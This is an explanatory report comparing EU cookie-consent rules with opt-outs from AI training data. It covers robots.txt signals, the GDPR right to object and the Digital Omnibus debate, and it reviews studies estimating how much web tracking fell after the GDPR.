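# GDPR Cookie Consent, Actual Data Collection, and Opt-Out Rights over AI Training Data

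## How cookie consent and AI training opt-outs work

In the European Union, websites need visitors' permission to track them for advertising. Most sites ask for it through a consent notice, a banner or pop-up where visitors accept or refuse tracking. Such notices existed before 2018, but many more sites added them around 25 May of that year, when the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, took effect. Tracking here means following a person's browsing from one site to another. The classic tool is the third-party cookie, a small file that a company other than the site's operator places in the browser and reads later to recognise the visitor elsewhere. A tracker is any code or file used for tracking, with or without cookies.

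AI developers now face what looks like a similar demand for choice. Their models, including those behind chatbots, learn from a training set of text, images or other data, much of it from public web pages. Website owners can ask developers to leave out their pages, and individuals can object to the use of their personal data. The biggest difference is that cookie consent is opt-in, so collection needs a prior yes, while the choices over AI training are mostly opt-out, so collection goes ahead unless someone says no.

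Researchers have measured cookie consent for more than eight years and AI opt-outs for about three. How well the cookie findings predict what will happen with AI opt-outs depends on how similar the two mechanisms are.

### The two laws behind the notice

The older of the two laws is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. A directive sets a goal that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. The ePrivacy Directive originally only gave users a chance to opt out of having data stored on their devices. A 2009 amendment changed this to an opt-in by requiring their agreement first, as Kretschmer, Pennekamp and Wehrle recount in *Cookie Banners and Privacy Policies* (2021).

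The current rule is Article 5(3), under the heading *Confidentiality of the communications*. Anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, must clearly explain the purposes and get the user's consent. The rule exempts storage or access that is solely for transmitting a communication, or that is "strictly necessary" for a service the user has explicitly requested. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018), by Degeling, Utz and colleagues, gives cookies that remember a shopping cart or a login as examples of the second exemption. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal, so even a random number in a cookie is enough to trigger it.

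The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or other clear affirmative act. The legal commentary *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* points out that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not qualify. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must also pay close attention to whether the company made its service conditional on consent to processing data that the service did not need.

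A German case shows how the two laws fit together. Planet49 ran promotional games online, and its entry form had a pre-ticked box that players had to untick to refuse advertising cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this was not valid consent, according to its press release *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019). Pressing the entry button did not count as consent to cookies either, because consent has to be specific. The company also had to tell players how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could read them.

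Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows a company to use personal data. Another is legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its own interest against the person's. Kretschmer and colleagues give fraud prevention as a standard example. This ground is of limited help for cookies, because Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent to store or read information on a person's device, whatever the company does with the data afterwards. A program that copies public web pages for AI training reads from a web server rather than a visitor's device, so Article 5(3) does not apply. The company must still comply with the GDPR, but it can argue legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. This largely explains why cookies ended up with an opt-in and AI training with an opt-out.

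### One visit to one page

When a reader in Lyon opens an article on a newspaper's website, the browser requests the page from the newspaper's server and receives text and code. Some of that code makes the browser contact other companies, such as an advertising exchange, an audience-measurement firm or a social network whose button appears beside the headline. Each company receives at least the reader's IP address and usually the address of the page. If a company has previously stored a cookie in the browser, the browser sends it back, and the company can recognise the reader.

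When a page has space for an advertisement, companies, brokers and advertising platforms acting for thousands of advertisers may bid for it in an auction while the page loads, to show an advertisement that fits the reader's profile. The Court of Justice of the European Union described this process, called real-time bidding, in *Vente aux enchères de données à caractère personnel à des fins publicitaires* (2024), and noted that consent has to come before the targeted advertisement.

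On a site that follows the law, the notice appears and the tracking code does not run until the reader consents. The newspaper typically rents the notice from a consent management platform, a company whose software shows the notice, records the choice and passes it to advertisers. Many of these platforms use an industry standard that the advertising association IAB Europe sets out in *The Transparency & Consent Framework (TCF) v2.3*. The standard has roles for publishers (here the newspaper), consent management platforms, and "vendors", the outside companies that want the data and ordinarily have no direct contact with the reader.

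When the reader clicks "refuse", the platform's software turns the answer into a string of characters, stores a cookie on the reader's device, and shares the string with the data brokers and advertising platforms in the auction, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Recipients can work out from the string what the reader accepted or objected to, so even a refusal circulates as data in the advertising system. The Court of Justice has held that the string is personal data, Privacy Laws & Business reported in *Court of Justice rules on IAB Europe’s role in real time bidding*. The newest version of the standard, which participants had to adopt by 28 February 2026, also requires the string to include a section on the vendors disclosed to the reader.

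*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a site to comply. The site can contain no tracking requests, block data collection until the visitor agrees, or let the data be sent with a marker of the visitor's choice and rely on the recipient to delete what it should not have. In the third case, the visitor's data leaves the browser even after a refusal, and nobody outside the receiving company can see whether it deletes anything. Yu and colleagues call the advertising industry's reliance on this arrangement a "fundamental design flaw". An outside researcher can, however, check whether the browser contacts a tracker at all, and if it doesn't, the tracker gets no data from that visit.

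Sites also depend on the companies they work with because browsers enforce a same-origin policy, a security rule that keeps one site's code away from another site's data. The rule protects people's bank accounts, but it also prevents the newspaper from deleting an advertising company's cookie. Degeling and colleagues concluded that refusing third-party cookies requires the third party to cooperate.

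Ignoring the notice and reading on has the same legal effect as refusing, because inactivity is not consent. The site may not track readers unless they agree. Their choice covers only that site, and the next one will show its own notice.

### From a web page to a model

The same newspaper article can also end up in an AI model, without any involvement from the reader in Lyon. A program called a crawler first fetches the web page automatically. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Others use pages gathered by someone else, most often Common Crawl, an organisation whose crawler, CCBot, copies large parts of the web into a public archive. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) calls Common Crawl the main source of web data for training AI models.

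A developer then turns the raw pages into a training set, typically by stripping out menus and spam, removing duplicates, and choosing the languages and kinds of text it wants. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until the model predicts the material well. Each page in the training set contributes a little to these numbers rather than being stored as a separate document.

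This makes the timing of a refusal matter more than it does for cookies. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problem. It covers a workshop that the Internet Architecture Board, an internet engineering body unconnected to the advertising association IAB Europe, held in September 2024 with AI companies, publishers, engineers and civil society groups. The report describes a gap between crawl time and inference time, when a finished model produces an answer. A site's preferences are visible when the crawler arrives, but they have usually been lost by the time the model answers a question, because the model draws on all of its parameters at once and nobody can pick out the part that came from one page. If an author allows only non-commercial use, a general-purpose model cannot apply that condition, so the developer can either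 leave the text out or build a separate model for every combination of conditions.

Participants at the workshop also pointed out that preferences change, while models take a long time to build and are hard to update. Readers can stop future tracking by withdrawing cookie consent. If a newspaper refuses AI training, that can affect the next crawl and perhaps the next model, but probably not a model already in use.

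Some AI programs open web pages for reasons other than gathering training data. A user-triggered fetcher, for example, opens a page so that a chatbot can use it to answer a user's question. Whether a training opt-out covers this depends on its wording.

### Three places to say no

A website's operator can opt out of AI training through robots.txt, a public text file in which the operator asks named crawlers to stay away. For example, an entry might ask GPTBot to stay away from the whole site. The file does not block access, so a crawler can still fetch pages if its operator ignores the request. Newer variants let website operators refuse by purpose instead of by crawler. With Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, an operator can add "ai-train=no" to the file to refuse training while still allowing search. In EU law, such a statement can serve as a rights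 reservation, the copyright opt-out that removes content from the general permission for text and data mining. Without any statement, crawling is allowed by default.

The choice belongs to whoever controls the site's robots.txt file, who is often not the person who made the content. Somebody who posts photographs on a large platform cannot edit the platform's robots.txt, and a site's file does not cover copies of its text on other sites. Authors can embed a preference in an image so that it travels with the image, but Nottingham and Krishnan record that such labels are easy to strip out and that many sites routinely do so to make files smaller.

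Even site owners often leave the choice to their platform. When a platform sets a signal on behalf of its users, Lawenda calls this delegated consent. The online-shop platform Shoptet sets its customers' sites to refuse AI training by default, and shop owners can change this. The website builder Squarespace has a similar setting, but it is off until the owner turns it on. If an owner has never considered AI training, the host's default can therefore determine whether the site refuses it.

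**The right to object under the GDPR** belongs to the individual and applies only where a company relies on certain legal grounds, including legitimate interest. AI developers often rely on legitimate interest for training, although lawyers dispute whether they may (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The EU's pending Digital Omnibus would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal ground for AI, but the Parliament has yet to settle its position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing rules still apply.

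Objecting takes more effort than clicking on a banner. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to object to processing of personal data*, the person has to contact the company and give grounds that relate to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate reasons to continue or needs the data for certain legal claims. With direct marketing, it must stop as soon as it receives the objection. Companies that process data online must offer an online way to object, and they must mention the right in their first communication with the person. These rules help a customer more than they help someone whose name a crawler picked up from a local newspaper. That person may never have heard from the company, which uses their data by default until they object.

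Chatbot and social media companies may offer an account setting that lets users decide whether their conversations or posts are used for AI training. Each company designs its own setting and chooses the default, so there is no single default across services. The setting covers only what a user types or uploads in that service, not pages about the same person elsewhere on the web. The choice is simpler to carry out than a cookie refusal because the company that records it must also apply it, without relying on a chain of intermediaries.

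### From a notice to less data

Arguments about consent tend to run four different events together. A site shows a notice. Software records a choice. The recipient honours that choice. Less data gets collected. None of these guarantees the next. A banner whose only button is "OK" is a notice with no choice behind it, and an advertising company can receive a perfectly recorded refusal and ignore it. Even an honoured refusal may change little if the same data arrives by another road. A simple formula keeps the steps apart:

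**R = c × r × h × (1 − s)**

*R* is the share of collection that the choice removes. It is zero if nothing changes and one if collection stops. The unit of collection has to stay the same throughout. For cookies, it might be contacts between browsers and trackers, and for AI, the amount of text that enters training sets. Counting websites can mislead for AI because one newspaper archive holds more text than many nearly empty sites.

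*c* is the share of data collection covered by a working choice. Collection doesn't count as covered if the banner has only an "OK" button or if the notice doesn't control the tracker. For AI training, *c* depends on whose choice is counted, because a forum's operator may be able to refuse the collection of a post when the post's author cannot.

*r* is the refused share of the part that *c* covers. A person who ignores the question counts as refusing under opt-in and as agreeing under opt-out, so the default can make *r* very high or very low even when people are equally indifferent. *r* also includes refusals that a platform has preset, even if the site's owner doesn't know about them.

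*h* is the share of those refusals that recipients honour. If a site sends data along with a marker, the recipient honours the refusal by discarding the data. Of the four, *h* is the hardest to observe from outside. A researcher can watch which trackers a browser contacts, and a site's operator can look up which crawlers have visited, but neither can see what a company does with data after receiving it. When the workshop participants discussed trust, their most common complaint was the lack of any way to monitor compliance.

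*s* is the share of the data that the collector still obtains by another route, measured against all the data that honoured refusals should have removed. A tracking company without cookies may still recognise a device by its mix of settings, a technique called browser fingerprinting. An AI developer whose crawler stays away from a newspaper's site may find the same article in an older archive or on a site that copied it. Only the share that stays removed counts, which is 1 − *s*.

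Because the terms multiply, *R* can never be larger than the smallest of them. A law that puts a notice on every website therefore achieves little if hardly anyone refuses or if recipients ignore the refusals. The terms can also work against each other. If many people refuse, collectors have more reason to look for another way to collect data, so a rise in *r* may bring a rise in *s*.

The formula also omits one way a consent rule can reduce tracking. A newspaper may decide that a tracker earns too little to be worth asking about, and remove it for all visitors. Because nobody has refused anything, *R* doesn't include this reduction, and the total fall in tracking after a new law could be larger than refusals alone would explain.

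## Four views on whether choice reduces collection

Most disputes over consent rules are about which of these terms is the weak one and whether a law can raise it. Four positions recur. They overlap, and some people hold one on cookies and another on AI training.

### Permission before collection

Some scholars and campaigners think consent rules add notices without stopping most data collection, and they expect AI opt-outs to do the same. Cookie measurements offer some support for this view. *User Tracking in the Post-cookie Era* (Papadogiannakis and Kourtellis, 2021) found that more than 75% of tracking activity happened either before visitors could choose or after they had refused every cookie.

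In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, the American law professors Solove and Hartzog (2024) trace the failure to the idea of individual choice. They say that most privacy law follows an "Individual Control Model", which gives people notices, rights and choices and expects them to manage their own data. They argue that nobody can do this at scale, because a person deals with too many companies and can't learn enough about each to weigh the risks. Removing deception from banners would not fix the model, because a company could still tempt people and, when that goes badly, blame them for not caring about their privacy. Solove and Hartzog base their view of human nature on Kafka's characters, who submit to authority without being forced. The fiction illustrates this view vividly but doesn't prove it, and the argument about scale doesn't depend on it.

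They want the law to limit what organisations may collect, use and disclose, whatever the individual has agreed to, and they cite the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act as recent laws that mostly work this way. They do not call for opt-in consent because, they write, it relies on individual control just as opt-out does, and companies will simply lure people into opting in.

Campaigners for creators want companies to ask permission first. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex (2024) calls opt-out schemes unfair to creators and ineffective in practice. Newton-Rex, a musician and former vice president for audio at the AI company Stability AI, now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for ethical generative AI.

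Newton-Rex's main argument is that opt-outs miss copies. He has released music on MySpace, SoundCloud, Spotify and his own website, and other people have recorded and shared it, so he considers it all but impossible to opt out everything he has made. Neither robots.txt nor a label inside the file reliably protects a song that also plays in a stranger's YouTube video. Developers could check a central register of opted-out works before training, but he thinks recognition software would miss altered versions, bootleg concert recordings and lyrics inside a larger work. In the formula, *s* stays high even if every developer obeys every request.

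Newton-Rex also expects few people to opt out, whatever their preference. He writes that only 10% of AudioSparx's members opted out when the music library made a training deal with Stability AI, while 93% of musicians polled in Australia and New Zealand wanted AI companies to pay for training. He attributes the gap to people not knowing that they can opt out, or how to. Some of the gap may have another cause, since the poll was about payment and opting out doesn't get musicians paid.

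He accepts opt-outs for things like organ donation and marketing email, where silence does the person no harm or there is a clear moment to decline. He thinks AI training meets neither condition, because the model competes with the musician and nobody sends the musician a message offering a way to opt out. A late refusal also leaves existing models in use, and developers can train new models on their output. Rasin (2025) similarly calls opt-out schemes "an empty promise to creators", although technology companies present them as a workable compromise.

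European law already requires consent before tracking, so if the cookie consent rules failed, they failed as opt-ins. Newton-Rex, who wants AI companies to get permission before training, therefore needs a reason to expect an opt-in to work better there. The most likely reason is that a rights holder negotiating a licence, unlike someone clicking a cookie banner, can ask for money and has good reason to read the terms. This holds for a record label but is weaker for someone who once posted a comment on a forum, because a company could collect that person's permission by adding one more button.

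### A refusal that is easy and binding

Max Schrems, who chairs the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, blames the design of the banners, not the idea of asking for consent. According to noyb, only about 3–10% of people want tracking, depending on the study, but companies reach consent rates of up to 90% with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards an answer, such as a hidden "no" button. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) calls banners a tool for "malicious compliance" and adds that EU law doesn't require them, because a site that doesn't track people doesn't need to ask for consent.

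On this view, people will refuse once refusing is as easy as accepting, and sites will make it easy once a regulator requires it. In August 2021 noyb filed 422 complaints about misleading banners. One concerned ORF.at, Austria's most visited news site, whose banner had no reject option on its first screen. In October 2024 the Austrian data protection authority ordered the site to show equally prominent accept and reject buttons, and according to noyb a court has since backed the authority. The order came more than three years after the complaint, which is slow if regulators have to deal with banners one at a time.

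An automatic preference signal could cover many sites at once. Article 88b of the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have let people set their choices in the browser and obliged websites to respect them. Schrems compares this with the language preference that browsers already send. noyb stresses that people could still decide site by site, so they might accept tracking by a newspaper and refuse it from Google. Media outlets would be exempt from the rule. Sebastian Zimmeck, who worked on *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, makes a similar case for Global Privacy Control, an existing signal, in IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*.

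Supporters insist on a binding signal because voluntary ones have failed. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced Do Not Track, a one-click request that the advertising industry ignored (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). Germany later created a legal framework for consent managers, programs that handle a person's choices across websites. But a digital ministry regulation let trackers ignore these programs' signals, and by June 2026 the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one.

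The Council has now removed Article 88b from its version of the Omnibus. Cornelißen reports that the Council kept a requirement for one-click refusal and would stop sites from asking again about the same purpose for at least four months. Each refusal would be easier, but people would still have to answer each site separately.

By the same reasoning, AI training needs a standard opt-out signal, a duty to honour it and someone to inspect compliance. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop quickly agreed that the current state of AI opt-outs harmed both publishers and AI companies. Publishers have to find out how each company accepts opt-outs, then keep watching for new companies and policy changes. Some participants doubted that stating a preference was enough without a way to enforce it or audit compliance. Yet participants broadly agreed to leave enforcement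 and auditing out of the first round of standards work, so inspection would have to come from elsewhere.

On AI, noyb's position is closer to Newton-Rex's. In October 2026 noyb called the Council's plan to let companies use personal data for AI without consent "digital expropriation". It objected that the rule would cover people who had never been customers of an AI company, and data they had entered decades ago. The two stances are consistent because the law already forbids tracking by default, and a signal would mainly save people clicks, whereas the Council's text would allow AI training by default.

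### Whoever sets the default

A default setting applies to everyone who does nothing, so researchers who study defaults ask who chose it. Lawenda cites earlier work on cookie consent, in which preselected options and the position of a notice changed people's answers. Lawenda concludes from this that consent management platforms and their defaults determine most of the signals users send.

AI opt-outs follow the same pattern in the five countries Lawenda studied, where platform and hosting defaults set between 15% and 78% of them. Unlike cookie interfaces, which often favour collection, these platforms preset a refusal, so one company can opt thousands of small shops out of AI training with a single decision.

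It is legally unsettled whether a platform's preset counts as the rights holder's own decision. Lawenda compares three designs. A preset refusal, with a notice telling owners how to change it, covers the most sites. Asking owners at sign-up, as Cloudflare does for new domains, gives the clearest evidence of an informed choice. Leaving the decision entirely to owners gives them the most freedom, but most never act.

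Cloudflare's settings matter because the company provides security and other services to roughly one-fifth of the internet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare Wades Into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, describes such infrastructure companies as gatekeepers that can combine the signal, the blocking and the payment in one product. Keller has a stake as an editor of a competing vocabulary for AI preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body.

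Still, events in 2025 support the point. The IETF group missed its August target, and by the end of the year its chairs had cut the draft to two categories, with no settled agreement on either. Cloudflare launched Content Signals. A publisher-backed licensing standard that had started from the IETF draft then adopted Cloudflare's terms. Keller worries that site owners, who often don't own the rights to what they publish, will gain more control than copyright law gives them, at the expense of researchers, libraries and other lawful users.

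Cloudflare presents its tools as a way to keep the web open. In *Giving users choice with Cloudflare’s new Content Signals Policy*, Allen argues that without them, site operators have to either risk unwanted uses or put their content behind a login and lose readers. By default, Cloudflare customers who block training will also block crawlers that gather pages for both search and training, including those of larger firms such as Google. The software developer Willison wondered whether Cloudflare had enough influence to make Google reconsider using one crawler for both.

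The dispute over Article 88b was also about who asks users for consent, and where. In a paper posted on Germany's lobbying register, Google warned of a "potentially catastrophic effect on the user experience" if browser-level choices became binding on websites. Bert Verschelde, director of privacy at the publisher DPG Media, told Digiday that as many as 75% of EU browsers might reject targeted advertising by default. He expected large platforms whose users log in to benefit most. Euronews (2026) reported that other critics feared new gatekeepers. noyb replied that Google was treating a choice people could make site by site as a "kill switch" for all advertising. But Verschelde and Schrems agree that the way users are asked for consent strongly affects how they answer.

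### An opt-out as a fair balance for AI

The Commission and the Council both want AI developers to be able to use personal data without first asking for consent. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would clarify when developers can rely on legitimate interest. It lists safeguards such as greater transparency and "an unconditional right to object", in the words of a Council of the EU document. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also recommended adopting the article.

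Member states accepted the idea only recently. They still opposed the article in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council's October text allows it but keeps the duty to weigh the company's interest against the person's. Cornelißen explains that the existing right to object would apply to AI whatever legal ground a company used. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens’ rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

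The Council document on Article 88c doesn't compare AI opt-outs with cookie banners, but there is a good case that banners are a poor guide to them. A visitor faces a new question on every site, whereas a site operator can write one refusal for many crawlers to read. The EU's copyright directive requires that refusal to be machine-readable, and the AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and obeying it. Keller notes that signatories to the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. In December 2025, the Commission began a consultation on which opt-out protocols AI providers should respect.

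There are also far fewer recipients to supervise. A cookie notice often asks for consent to share data with thousands of companies, according to noyb, while Lawenda singles out seven major AI operators. AI developers may also have less to lose by complying. A tracking company that can't recognise a visitor loses what it sells, whereas one AI vendor at the 2024 workshop said there were "plenty of tokens available" (the short pieces of text that models process) for training even if many sites opted out. This is a single vendor's remark from two years ago, but it gives a reason to expect better compliance than with cookies.

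An opt-in would also be hard to run, because AI developers have no contact with most of the people named on public web pages. Newton-Rex cites this lack of contact as a problem with opt-outs. Wider refusals could also have drawbacks for other people. Nottingham and Krishnan report fears of "locking down the Web", and public-interest participants in the IETF group warned that letting publishers restrict how finished AI systems use their pages could limit freedom of expression.

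Being machine-readable can't alone explain why AI opt-outs should fare better, because cookie refusals are machine-readable too once the consent platform has turned them into a string, and so was Do Not Track. The case for AI opt-outs also fits website operators much better than individuals, who under the existing right to object have to contact each company and give reasons. The Commission's "unconditional" right would have removed the need to give reasons. noyb complains that the Council's reference to the existing right adds nothing, because that right would apply anyway. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that the new rule could create a presumption in favour of large-scale data reuse.

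AI developers have also resisted broader opt-outs. Keller recounts that at the IETF they opposed categories that would let publishers refuse to let deployed models use their content, for example to generate summaries. Developers that also run search engines argued that search now depends so heavily on AI that they could not provide it to sites that refused all AI uses.

### The disputed questions

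Five questions divide these positions:

- Did tracking fall after the GDPR, and was that because people refused? If sites dropped trackers because they didn't want to ask, that would support Newton-Rex's demand for permission, even if few people ever clicked "refuse". If tracking hardly fell, the case that Solove and Hartzog make against relying on consent at all becomes stronger.

- Who really makes the choice? If platforms and banner designers largely determine *r*, a high refusal rate reveals little about what people want. The equal buttons that noyb asks for would remove one kind of pressure, but someone would still have to decide what happens when a person ignores them.

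- Do recipients honour a refusal? Advocates of a binding signal need inspection to raise *h*. Defenders of the AI opt-out need *h* to be high already among the few large developers, or easy to raise.

- Does an honoured refusal keep the data out of models? If Newton-Rex is right that copies make *s* large, neither a binding signal nor a protective default will remove much from training sets.

- Are the two cases alike? A tracker wants to recognise a particular person repeatedly, while an AI developer needs a great deal of text but seldom any one page. This could make AI refusals cheaper to honour. They may also achieve less, because a page copied once can remain in archives and models long after its owner has refused.

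## Whether tracking fell after the GDPR

Tracking on European websites kept growing after May 2018, but probably more slowly than it would have without the GDPR. By the end of 2019, sites covered by the law had roughly 10% fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, European visitors' browsers contacted at most half as many trackers as browsers elsewhere before the visitor clicked anything.

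These findings are compatible because a site can either remove a tracker or hold it back until a visitor accepts. A researcher who loads pages without touching the consent notice sees a fall in both cases and can't tell them apart, while one who gathers data from real visitors, some of whom accept, mainly sees the removals.

### The first counts

Libert, Graves and Nielsen loaded the home pages of over 200 news sites in seven countries in April 2018 and again in July, using a fresh browser profile each time and clicking on nothing (*Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR*, Reuters Institute, 2018). The average number of third-party cookies per page fell by 22%. It fell by 45% in the UK, where news sites had set the most cookies in April, and by 6% in Germany, where they had set the second fewest. In Poland it rose by 20%, largely because of four sites.

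The average number of outside companies' domains per page fell only from 41 to 40. Companies can receive some data without setting a cookie, so the fall in cookies overstates the fall in data leaving the browser. Libert and colleagues suggested that some of the missing cookies may have been set only after a visitor responded to a notice. They also suggested a "housecleaning" effect, in which publishers used the new law as an occasion to remove old code. The sharing tool AddThis, for example, fell from 20% of the sites to 10%. The researchers did not claim that the law had caused the changes.

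Hu and Sastry (2019), in *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*, visited the 100 most popular sites in the UK one week before the law took effect and one week after. The average number of third parties fell by more than 10%. Most of the fall came from sites whose notice offered a choice, where the average number of third-party cookies went from 34 to 28. The average went from 16 to 15 on sites with a notice but no choice, and stayed at 13 on sites without a notice. Hu and Sastry accepted each site's default settings, so the fall is less likely to be due to sites waiting for a click before setting cookies.

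Hu and Sastry also collected a year of browsing records from volunteers, including nine in the UK. The number of third-party cookies per site dipped in the spring of 2018 and was back near its old level by January 2019. Hu and Sastry concluded that people were not using their new choices to protect their privacy. Nine people are too few to support that conclusion for a whole country, and the number may have risen again because sites put back the third parties they had removed.

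Urban and colleagues (2020) studied cookie syncing, in which two tracking companies match their separate identifiers for the same visitor so that they can exchange data. Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2021) report in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* that Urban's team found fewer of these connections when the law took effect, a slight rise later, and no lasting change in the number of trackers on sites. A drop in syncing does not necessarily mean that less data is collected, since each company can still collect data on its own.

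### Comparing sites inside and outside the law

All of these studies compare tracking before and after the law, so they attribute to the law everything else that changed in between. The biggest problem is that tracking was already growing. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The sites contacted fewer third-party domains shortly after the GDPR took effect, but the general upward trend hardly changed. With a trend like this, a comparison over a few weeks can pick up a temporary dip, and two years of growth can hide a real effect.

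The starting date matters too. In Hu and Sastry's browsing records, the decline began in March 2018, around the time widely used consent software was being introduced. A count from April may therefore already reflect some early compliance, which would make the later fall look too small.

A comparison group helps with the first problem. Researchers find sites or visits the law does not cover, measure how much tracking grew there, and assume that tracking on covered ones would have grown by the same amount without the law. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences.

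Lukic and colleagues analyzed records of 2.6 billion page loads between April 2018 and December 2019, from about five million people who used privacy software made by Cliqz or Ghostery. For each of 718 websites, they counted the tracker providers, the companies that own at least one tracker on the site, separately for European and American visitors. They separated the visitors because the GDPR covers a European site whoever visits it, but covers a foreign site only when it handles the data of people in Europe. American visits to sites aimed at audiences outside Europe fall outside the law, so the researchers used these as the comparison group.

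| Average tracker providers per site | April 2018 | May 2018 to December 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the GDPR | 8.33 | 12.22 | +3.89 |
| Comparison group | 8.50 | 13.59 | +5.09 |

If the covered group had grown as much as the comparison group, it would have reached 8.33 + 5.09 = 13.42 providers. It reached 12.22. The law's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of about 1.2 providers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 1.9), or 9%. Lukic and colleagues give 8%, which is what the rounded figures of 12 and 13 produce. A before-and-after count of the covered visits alone would have shown a 47% rise, which might have suggested that the law increased tracking.

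The effect was strong in August 2018, faded by December, then returned in January 2019 and lasted through the year. Lukic and colleagues suggest that a large fine against Google that January may have contributed to the return, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it has only one month of data from before the law, April 2018. The method depends on the two groups having moved in parallel before then, which can't be checked with one month of data. The data provider had also recently merged the Cliqz and Ghostery records, which slightly lowered its tracker counts.

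The same team later repeated the work with a full year of data from before the GDPR took effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) covers 294 websites with records for every month from May 2017 to December 2019, and counts trackers instead of the companies behind them. The average rose from 16.6 trackers to 22.8 on European sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. By the same calculation, the European sites would have had 26.7 trackers without the law, so they had about four fewer, or 14.8%. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.8 to 7.1 trackers.

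This version is better on timing, but the two groups started with very different numbers of trackers, which makes the law's effect harder to estimate. The 14.8% figure is based on the assumption that, without the law, both groups would have added the same number of trackers. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the effect was much larger, and a calculation by Miller and colleagues on a logarithmic scale implies a reduction of nearly 40%. The effect could also be smaller than 14.8%, because sites with few trackers may have been catching up with the rest, in which case the gap would have narrowed anyway. Miller and colleagues tested whether the groups had moved in parallel before the law and concluded that they probably had.

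They also divided the sites in other ways and used other statistical methods, which gave reductions of between 0.8 and 5.3 trackers per site. The smallest came from a much wider sample of 29,735 websites, where the estimate was 1.1 or 0.8 trackers depending on how they decided which sites were European. The four-tracker figure may therefore be too high for the web as a whole.

The team's two papers differ on where the reduction happened. In the 2021 paper, the largest fall was on news sites, and advertising trackers fell more than any other type. In the 2024 paper, there was no significant fall on news sites or in advertising trackers. The team found fewer analytics trackers, which measure how people use a site. Each site also had about two fewer trackers that both collect and share personal data, and about one fewer "essential" tracker, a category that includes services for delivering images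 and video. The overall reduction is better supported than any account of which trackers disappeared.

The GDPR may also have affected the comparison group. Lukic and colleagues found that 9% of the sites they checked showed American visitors a consent notice although they didn't have to. According to Miller and colleagues, the published version of Peukert's study found that sites outside the EU reduced their trackers by 12.5%, compared with 7.9% for EU sites. If sites outside the EU removed trackers because of the GDPR, subtracting their growth in trackers also subtracts part of the law's effect, and the estimates above are too low.

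### Which companies lost ground

Small tracking companies may have lost more than large ones. Miller and colleagues and Lukic and colleagues both cite *Privacy & Market Concentration*, in which Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies just after the law took effect, but that the drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. Sites were more likely to drop a small provider than a large one. Market concentration rose by 17%, and *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) names Google and Facebook as the main beneficiaries. Peukert and colleagues also found that Google gained market share while other providers lost some or stayed level.

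A site owner who worries about fines has a reason to behave this way. The GDPR can make a website jointly responsible for what its tracking companies do, and a large company may look like a safer partner than an unknown one. The Reuters Institute's April and July counts only partly fit this explanation. Google's reach on news sites barely changed, from 97% to 96%, while several smaller companies lost ten percentage points or more. But Facebook's reach also fell, from 75% to 70%.

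Miller and colleagues found no increase in concentration. In their data, European sites lost about two trackers from providers with a high market share, and had no significant loss among the rest. Part of the conflict may come from what each team counted. If a site uses four Google trackers and removes two, the loss appears in a count of trackers but not in a count of companies. The teams also covered different periods. Johnson's team described the months after the law took effect, while Miller's average runs to the end of 2019. The evidence for a shift towards Google is good for 2018 and uncertain after that.

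Concentration is also not obviously bad for privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) points out that adding a tracking company to a page lowers concentration but exposes the visitor to one more company. A merger does the opposite. Someone who wants as few companies as possible to know their habits might prefer a concentrated market, although each remaining company would know more.

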